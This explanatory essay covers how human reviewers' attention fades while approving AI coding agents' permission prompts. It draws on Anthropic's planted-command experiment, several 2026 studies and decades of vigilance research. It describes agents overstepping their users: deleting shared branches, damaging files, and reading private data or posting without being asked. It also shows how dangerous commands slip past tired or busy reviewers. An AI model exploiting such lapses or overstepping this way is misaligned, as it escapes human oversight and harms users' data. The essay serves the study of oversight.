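# How reviewers' attention declines over long runs of routine approvals, and how interfaces can restore it before a high-risk item

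## The approval task and how its errors are measured

Approval fatigue is the everyday name for approving requests without close attention after reviewing many of them. The term appears in writing on computer security and on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and stop along the way to ask their user for permission. Baggage screeners and air traffic controllers also watch long streams of unremarkable events for the rare one that matters, and psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring in the laboratory since the 1940s. Similarly, a reviewer, the person who approves or rejects each item, works through a run, an unbroken series of items, and almost all of them are harmless.

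### A developer and a coding agent

For example, a developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. Under manual approval, the agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file and shows a permission prompt, which displays the command and lets the developer allow or refuse it. The developer allows it to run the tests, search the project for a function name, edit a file, and run the tests again. These are routine items, safe to approve.

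A high-risk item is a request whose approval could cause serious or irreversible harm, and it may look just like a routine request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected a set by matching their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The danger may also be missing from the prompt entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

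Approval prompts are frequent, and they interrupt developers who are trying to do something else, such as fix a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

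Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since August 2026, Anthropic has started new sessions on its individual and team plans in a mode where an automated classifier checks commands instead of the user. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

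### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

Each decision has one of four outcomes. The reviewer can reject a high-risk item (a hit) or approve it (a miss), and can reject a routine item (a false alarm) or approve it (a correct approval). The hit rate, H, is the share of high-risk items the reviewer rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of routine items the reviewer rejects. Prevalence is the share of all items that are high-risk.

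Suppose that 5 requests in 1,000 are high-risk, a prevalence of 0.5%, and that the developer has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. (Laboratory tasks can be more generous with their targets. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, put 10 critical trials in every 300, a prevalence of 3.3%.)

| | Rejects | Approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 high-risk items | 4 hits | 1 miss |
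| 995 routine items | about 20 false alarms | about 975 correct approvals |

Judged by accuracy alone, this developer, who is right 97.9% of the time, is a worse reviewer than someone who approves everything without looking, who is right 99.5% of the time.

Because 995 of the 1,000 decisions concern routine items, accuracy mostly measures how often the reviewer approves those. It also counts both errors equally, although a false alarm may delay work by a minute and a miss may lead to the loss of a database. Careful developers also get little encouragement from experience, because only 4 of roughly 24 rejections stop anything harmful and the other 20 just delay the work.

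The approval rate, which is the easiest figure for companies to collect, has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone cannot establish it. The developer in the example catches four in five high-risk commands and still approves 97.6% of all requests. A second developer who rejected 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, would approve 97% and catch 3% of the high-risk ones. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which better supports its interpretation, though plans can need changes for many reasons unrelated to danger. Measuring the hit rate directly gives better evidence, as in Anthropic's 2026 experiment, where paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

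### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone is still ambiguous. A reviewer may miss a destructive command because it looked just like a safe one, or because it looked somewhat suspicious but not enough for the reviewer to refuse it. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Psychologists first applied it to perception and later to X-ray reading, jury verdicts and factory inspection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as the same kind of task.

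The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger. High-risk commands give stronger impressions on average, but a harmless command can look odd and a destructive one can look ordinary, so on a graph the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects any item whose impression of danger exceeds a chosen level, called the criterion. Raising the criterion lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and lowering it raises both. To catch more high-risk items while rejecting fewer routine ones, the reviewer needs better sensitivity, meaning curves that overlap less.

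Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For a share p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with p of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The measure c is the criterion's position relative to the point where the curves cross. When rejection counts as detection, a positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

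For the developer above, d' is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and c is about 0.6. Suppose that after several hundred prompts, H has fallen from 0.80 to 0.50 and F from 0.02 to 0.002. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.002) is about −2.88, d' is still about 2.9, but c has risen to 1.4. The developer can still tell safe commands from harmful ones as well as before, but is much less inclined to stop a command. Accuracy has risen to 99.6%, even though the developer now lets through half of the high-risk commands.

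The same fall in H can have other causes. A developer might keep the original skill and criterion but read only five prompts in eight, approving the rest unread. Or the developer might read every prompt with the original criterion but distinguish the commands less well, perhaps because they have grown longer and more obscure.

| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c | Routine items rejected, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
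| At the start | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Wants more evidence | 0.50 | 0.002 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skips three prompts in eight | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Tells items apart less well | 0.50 | 0.113 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 112 |

False alarms help distinguish the last three rows, which would look like the same problem if only misses were counted. The distinction is imperfect because a reviewer who skips prompts shows both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, and neither number describes the skipping itself.

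Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change in response bias, meaning that the criterion has moved. Remedies based on that explanation would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had dropped. For phishing emails, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) suggest in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that efforts to change response bias bring a greater net benefit than efforts to raise sensitivity. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of laboratory work on long watches, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe how falling detection can reflect lower sensitivity, a more conservative criterion, or both.

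A criterion can also be a deliberate choice. Radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently were found to differ partly in how much evidence they required. They were then told to review all images with a loose criterion and recheck the positive ones with a strict one. Anthropic's command classifier uses much the same plan. Its quick first filter misses 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones, which gives a c just below 0. Adding a slower second check of the actions the filter blocks raises the miss rate to 17% and lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4%, which gives a c of about 0.8 and a d' of about 3.6. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the decimals are unreliable.

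Error rates are hard to estimate from small counts. With 5 high-risk items in 1,000, one extra miss lowers a reviewer's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that common vigilance tasks also produce too few false alarms to reliably estimate sensitivity and criterion.

If someone approves everything, H and F are both 0, where z is minus infinity, and most researchers then set d' to 0 by convention. One standard correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of items. With 5 high-risk and 995 routine items, it would give this person a d' of 1.9, even though they did not distinguish between the two kinds of item. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which can't be checked from approve-or-reject decisions alone.

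### The causes behind approval fatigue

Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they become less careful for several reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, about a third of whom said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee gave three reasons: there were too many requests to go through, the agent had worked reliably several times, and the requests had become similar. On the last of these, the interviewee said, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". This could describe someone who no longer takes in the prompt, or someone who reads it and reasonably expects it to be safe.

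Four causes are worth keeping apart:

- **Time on task.** Detection falls, or responses slow, as a monitoring task goes on, a change that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.
- **Expectation.** When high-risk items are rare, the reviewer comes to expect a safe one and needs stronger evidence to believe otherwise.
- **Divided attention with trust.** A reviewer who has other work to do checks a system less once it has been reliable, which researchers call automation complacency.
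- **Habituation.** The prompt itself draws a weaker response because the reviewer has seen the same box so many times.

Fatigue, habituation to the approval box, an expectation that commands are safe, and distraction can all lower the hit rate. One developer may be subject to all of them in an afternoon, but they call for different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but the box will look the same afterwards. Changing its appearance may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing it, but gives no new reason for suspicion to a developer who reads each command and expects it to be safe because several hundred others were. That developer's criterion for flagging a command has to shift, and a believable sign that a particular command is unusual may do more to shift it than a general plea for care. A developer who is busy in another window when the prompt appears may be neither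 tired nor complacent about the risk. For that developer, it could help to change when the agent asks for approval or how often it needs to.

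## What reviewers of AI agents' permission prompts catch and miss

In 2026, before replacing manual approval as the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed. A harmless imitation of a high-risk item, inserted to see whether the reviewer catches it, is called a planted test item.

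Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. With a sample this large, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
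|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through, so some commands were probably hard for anybody to recognise as dangerous. This weakens one argument for keeping a person involved, that people notice things a classifier can't. A developer at work might do better on the classifier's misses than the testers, who were in an unfamiliar environment and didn't know things like which branch a colleague still needs.

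The experiment measured misses but not false alarms. A tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d' or criterion. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the article but paid developers in the chart caption. Anthropic also sells the alternative, auto mode, in which the classifier decides, and uses the same article to tell customers that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The 13.6% hit rate still looks poor despite these limitations, but no independent team has yet repeated the experiment.

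### How much of the failure comes from the decline

Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. People cite this fall of more than two-thirds as evidence of approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have rejected the command, 36 more than did, and the other 874 would still have approved it. The decline would matter more to a developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day, but on these figures even that developer would miss about five in six dangerous commands at the start of the day.

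Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap, or whether it did so at random. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. If the swap came after a fixed half hour, for example, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would have seen more prompts by then, and many of them would have landed in the late group without having tired at all. Anthropic also doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, though with even 100 people in the late group, a 12-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap probably doesn't come from the late commands being more obscure, since the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

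Random placement would show that something about the earlier prompts lowers the hit rate, but not which of the four causes is responsible. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has worked longer, seen more safe commands and looked at the same box more often, so the test can't separate these effects.

Without the false alarm rate, we also can't tell whether the testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just became less willing to refuse. Suppose the early testers rejected 3% of routine prompts, as Claude Code's users do, which would put their d' at about 0.9. If they were still rejecting 3% after 50 prompts, their d' had dropped to about 0.2, and they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If they were rejecting only 0.5% by then, their d' had not changed, and only their willingness to refuse had fallen.

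Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an action the user had not explicitly requested did harm that the model graded as at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. So people seem to let such actions through on their own projects, although a standing permission rule may have allowed some of them without a prompt. The gap between the two modes is harder to interpret, because users generally choose the mode themselves and may do so to suit the job.

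### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 its figure was 97%, which means the share of prompts that users refused had fallen by more than half.

The approval rate may have risen because people grew less attentive, but the agent may also have improved. Changes in settings probably don't explain the rise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These rules remove the commands that people find most routine, and switching prompts off removes the people who would have approved everything. Both should lower the approval rate for the prompts that remain.

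Even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when nearly everything is safe, so the rate alone can't settle the matter.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude outlines before it starts work, which rules out the explanation that they have stopped saying no to agents. But a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. A permission prompt concerns a step in work already under way, and often the user only wants the work to continue.

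The approval rate doesn't measure how closely people watch the agent between prompts. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who approves everything automatically while watching the screen may supervise the agent more closely than one who answers each prompt.

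In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. When they pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, and written comments on the code fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became less careful, arguing that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have inspected the code as deeply as before. That inference is weak, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. They acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate.

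### Studies in which people refused more

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got very different results from Anthropic's testers. Yan preregistered the experiment, publicly fixing the outcomes and analyses before collecting the main data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

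One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let 8 actions through and asked about the other 10, which included all the overreach. People in the last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Yan expected these rules to protect people better, but they did worse.

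| Who decides | People | Overreaching actions shown | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 34 | 238 | 40.3% |
| A model, which asks when unsure | 44 | 308 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 199 | 66.8% |

The 66.8% is partly due to selection. People who objected strongly to a kind of action could choose "never", which blocked it without a prompt, so the prompts that appeared went to people who had left the matter open. But selection does not explain all of the difference. Of all the overreaching actions in that group, including the 31 that a "never" rule blocked, 60.4% went ahead. Most people had chosen "ask" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when asked. Before the simulated day began, some participants had said, in answer to questions about similar actions, that the assistant should never take them. When a prompt for such an action appeared later in the session,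 which lasted about 11 minutes in total, these participants approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

The group that judged every action is the closest match to ordinary manual approval. These people rejected 59.7% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions, which gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. Their hit rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but the actions they judged were far less dangerous. It would have been higher without one mild item, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. They approved 32% of the remaining overreach. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can be glad of $12 travel insurance that they never asked for.

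In two other sources from 2026, people also rejected far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

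| Source | Prompts per person | Share that were bad | Bad ones rejected | Acceptable ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, over 50 for some | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 18 | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| scalex.dev | About 10 | About 34% | About two-thirds | No overall figure |

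The short runs in the last three studies can't be the main reason for the gap, because Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% even early on. The tasks also differed. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them.

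The studies also differed in their mix of good and bad prompts. When a third or a half of the prompts are bad, people soon learn to expect trouble. Yan's participants had reason to expect it from the start, because five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for, such as buying an optional pass or reading private messages. Anthropic's testers had no such warning and saw one bad prompt among dozens, which is much closer to a developer's working day.

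Yan also described each action in everyday language, whereas a developer has to read commands. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain much, because the players of the scalex.dev game read real commands in a hurry and still stopped about two in three of the bad ones. They knew that threats were coming, and their suspicion also caused false alarms. They blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. All these conditions differed between the studies, so nobody can say how much each one affected the results. Still, the contrast fits the idea that Anthropic's testers did badly mainly because they were busy and expected nothing to be wrong, and less because they had been reviewing for a long time.

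Some misses have more to do with what the prompt shows than with the reviewer's attention. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 43.3% of unsafe actions when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also gave the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. In the scalex.dev game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 64.7% of the requests to run `npm run analyze`, a short command that starts whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but even a fresh and conscientious reviewer who looks only at the prompt will approve the command.

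### The reasons developers give

The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied in 2026 describe their own reviewing more favorably. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, about a third said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many also said they look harder at certain requests, including 76.6% who do so when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% who do so when a request is unexpected.

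If that is accurate, a developer could approve nearly everything and still catch the commands that matter. Anthropic's testers, however, approved clearly dangerous commands 86% of the time. Either people overestimate their own vigilance, which would be unsurprising in a survey, or they take more care at work than in a test environment where nothing is at stake. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they pay less attention there. Anthropic's testers were in such an environment and may have reasoned the same way.

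Interviewees often gave practical reasons for being less careful. One read nothing because a delivery was due in three hours. Another said that approving each request defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the respondents, 31.8% said they step back once an agent has proved reliable. These are mostly decisions about where to spend time, and they don't necessarily mean the person is tired. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating a series of approvals as a preference, because the user may just have wanted to get on with the job.

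Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, a prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often agents damage files, since people don't report the runs where nothing goes wrong, but they are a reminder that tired reviewers can turn prompts off as well as ignore them.

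### Does the length of the run matter by itself?

None of the researchers above randomly assigned people to long and short runs. The scalex.dev data come closest to showing how attention changes over a run. Players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more towards the end of the game. But time was also running out, and scalex.dev suggests that players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands.

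In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers can also improve as they go. They had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the supplied checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these hidden defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 51.4% in the next three. The misses began long before anyone could have tired, and the programmers were mostly unaware of them, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses.

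The outcome of the previous task seemed to matter more than how long the programmers had been working. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the difference could easily be due to chance, even if its direction is not. But if one uneventful task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, fifty routine prompts are far more than enough to make a reviewer relax.

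In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan compares a system that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and treats attention as a budget that every routine request uses up. These are modelling results, as Turan notes, so the reviewer's fatigue is an assumption. Researchers could easily test it by placing the same dangerous command after 5, 25 or 100 routine prompts, chosen at random, and counting how often people reject the command and the routine prompts.

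## How detection declines with time on task

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were trained and motivated, but they began to miss signals after about half an hour. Mackworth built a simplified version of their task. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in 0.3-inch steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched the clock for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

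In Mackworth's clock experiment, published in 1948, correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour, even though the double jumps were easy to see (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). Detection then kept falling, but more slowly. Psychologists have reproduced the decline many times since. Signals in these experiments are rare. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour, which would be one in every 120 movements of a clock that moves once a second.

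Detection usually starts to decline within 15 minutes, and within 8 in demanding tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which people watch a stream of pictures and respond when one stays up for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8, because it produces a decline within three minutes. These times come from group averages, though. Individual observers rarely show the smooth early drop seen in the averages, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, and some show no decline at all.

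### Which tasks produce a larger decline

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies sorted the published vigilance experiments by the features of their tasks to see where sensitivity fell. They concluded that it falls only when a successive task is combined with a high event rate. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each item with a standard held in memory. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is in view, such as two lines that either match or don't. The event rate counts signals and harmless items together, and a high rate means an item at least every 2.5 seconds.

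Parasuraman then tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous version, people listened to bursts of noise and tried to detect a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive version, they listened to a repeated tone and tried to notice when it was slightly louder. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people became more reluctant to report a signal. Only those doing the successive task at the faster rate also became worse at telling signals from non-signals.

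In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 later studies, with 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity fell in far more kinds of task than the taxonomy allowed. They measured each decline as the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the session to the last, divided by a measure of random variation in the scores. They separated tasks with physical signals, such as a change in brightness, from tasks with symbols, such as digits. The number of conditions is in brackets.

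| Task | Physical signals | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous, fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, slow | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive, fast | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

A permission prompt is made of symbols, and the reviewer has to compare the command with what they remember of the project and their own instructions. Reviewing a prompt is therefore a successive task with symbols, and the declines for such tasks were fairly large at either speed. But only eight conditions were of this kind, so the figures are a weak basis for predictions about prompts.

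Newer experiments also cast doubt on the role of memory. Gartenberg and colleagues gave 57 students a 40-minute task with pairs of coloured letters, in one version that relied on a remembered standard and one that did not. The memory group responded more slowly, and did worse only when the researchers counted any response slower than 1.5 seconds as a miss, a common rule in this field. Even then, their accuracy did not fall any faster. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), 30 people compared the lengths of lines flashed on a screen. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter of the trials to 89% afterwards, with no difference between the versions with and without a memory load. False alarms were more common without the memory load, the opposite of what Curley and colleagues had predicted.

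Detection declines more when signals are weak, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, but it also declines when they are strong. In 1963, J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d') fell whether the task was easy, with a d' of 3, or hard, with a d' of 1.

Their observers watched a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused briefly. When J. F. Mackworth later compared this clock with the original, whose hand moved in jumps, sensitivity fell only on the steadily moving clock, where a signal could come at any instant. Uncertainty about timing may therefore worsen the decline, although Mackworth and Taylor had seen the same decline in people who knew how the signals were spread over the session. Uncertainty about location seems to matter less. Parasuraman found no difference in sensitivity between watching one source and watching several.

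### Why detection falls

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching for a rare event depletes a limited stock of mental resources. The task takes continuous effort, which leaves no time to refill the stock, and the observer starts to miss signals when it runs low. Evidence for this depletion theory includes people's reports that long watches are tiring and stressful, and the steeper declines that harder tasks often produce. Guidetti and colleagues also cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed as detection fell. Some researchers have proposed that the stock is glycogen, a reserve of sugar in the cells that support neurons, but Hemmerich and colleagues think it is too early to say whether glycogen plays a causal role.

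Mindlessness theory instead attributes the decline to the task being too dull. Because nearly every item calls for the same reaction, the observer begins to react automatically and stops examining each one. According to mind-wandering theory, the observer's attention also shifts to their own thoughts. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on, which is hard to reconcile with depletion theory, since daydreaming should draw on the same shrinking mental resources. But if the task is only boring, it is hard to explain why people find it so exhausting.

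Thomson and colleagues proposed resource-control theory to explain both the effort and the daydreaming. The theory assumes that a person's total attention stays constant. The mind wanders by default, and keeping attention on the task requires executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. As this control weakens, more attention goes to wandering and less to the signals. On an easy task, people can let their minds wander somewhat without making errors. The closely related opportunity-cost model does not assume that control weakens. Instead, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and a dull task gradually comes to seem less worthwhile than the alternatives.

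One way to separate these theories is to motivate people to try harder without giving them any rest. If they are using up a limited mental resource, extra effort might raise performance throughout the session, but detection should still fall at least as fast as before. If their attention is drifting elsewhere, strong enough motivation should reduce or eliminate the decline. Resource-control theory also predicts that control over attention and detection should decline together, and that people who maintain control should keep detecting signals.

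Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, analysing data from 589 of 617 participants. Participants worked for 33 minutes without a pause, with a new trial about every four seconds. Most trials showed a row of five arrows, and participants had to report which way the middle one pointed. In a fifth of all trials, the middle arrow sat slightly out of line, and participants had to press a different key. The hit rate was the share of these out-of-line arrows that they caught. The ordinary arrow trials measured executive control. People are slower and make more mistakes when the outer arrows point the opposite way from the middle one, and the size of this difference shows how well they can ignore a distraction.

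Over the session, participants' executive control worsened and their hit rate fell, as the theory predicts. Hits also fell faster among the third of participants whose control worsened most than among the third whose control did not worsen. But they fell in that second group too, where the theory predicts no decline. Across all participants, the correlation between worsening control and the change in hit rate was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Luna and colleagues call the support partial. The true link may be stronger, because their measure of each person's change in control was unreliable, which weakens correlations. Even so, a correlation can't show that weakening control causes the misses. Satterfield and colleagues had earlier tested this more directly by wearing down people's executive control before the watch began, and it made no difference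 to the decline.

No single theory of the decline has prevailed. Hemmerich and colleagues list evidence that both very easy and very demanding tasks produce a decline, and they favour accounts that combine the two. Rann and Almor (2025) reach a similar view in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. They had 123 people detect targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes, and found that when the decline began depended on the measure and on how fast the targets came.

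The psychologist Peter Hancock questions whether the decline is natural. He argues that researchers create it by forcing people to watch something they have no interest in. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance, but accept that motivation in a laboratory differs from motivation on the job.

### Falling sensitivity or a shifting criterion

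Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why hits decline. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that year that observers keep their sensitivity (d') but adopt a stricter criterion, demanding more evidence before they report a signal. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity itself falls. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. John Swets reviewed the experiments and found that a stricter criterion explained at least part of the decline almost every time, and often all of it. When d' did fall, it fell by about 20%. See and colleagues' 1995 analysis then shifted opinion back towards a loss of sensitivity.

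The question has been hard to settle partly because observers in these tasks raise very few false alarms. Of the two explanations, only a stricter criterion should make false alarms rarer. But if their rate is already close to zero, it can barely fall, so a shift in the criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a reviewer's true d' stays at 4 throughout a session. At first they reject 90% of high-risk items and about 1 routine item in 300. Later they become more reluctant to reject anything, and the rates fall to 70% of high-risk items and about 1 routine item in 4,000. A researcher who shows them 100 routine items in each period will probably see no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces both zero counts with half a rejection in 101 items. The estimated d' then falls from 3.9 to 3.1, although the reviewer's ability to tell the items apart hasn't changed.

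Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the evidence for falling sensitivity comes from this error, and designed an experiment to expose it. People read a stream of words and pressed a key for any four-legged animal. For one group, the other words were all everyday objects, which hardly anyone mistakes for an animal. For the other group, some were lures, animals without four legs, which were as common as the targets. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from all the words, it appeared to fall in both groups. When they used only the targets and the lures, where false alarms were frequent enough to count, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

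Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method of Thomson and colleagues. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature, including experiments with many false alarms in which sensitivity did fall. Thomson and colleagues' argument is strongest against evidence from the short, easy tasks that are common today.

Many researchers use A', which is supposed to track sensitivity without assuming bell curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A' fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. This problem affects the results of Gartenberg and colleagues, who reported a small fall in A' along with a stricter criterion. Hits and false alarms both fell, with the false alarm rate going from about 2% to 1.3%, which is what a criterion shift alone would produce.

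McCarley and Yamani varied signal strength to estimate lapses separately from sensitivity and criterion. An observer who misses even the most obvious signals has probably stopped looking for a moment. They found evidence that all three changed over time, with the criterion contributing most. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same method found clear evidence of change only in the criterion and lapses.

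If that holds up, people who have been watching for a long time can mostly still recognize a signal when they examine one, but they examine fewer items and need more evidence before deciding that an item is a signal.

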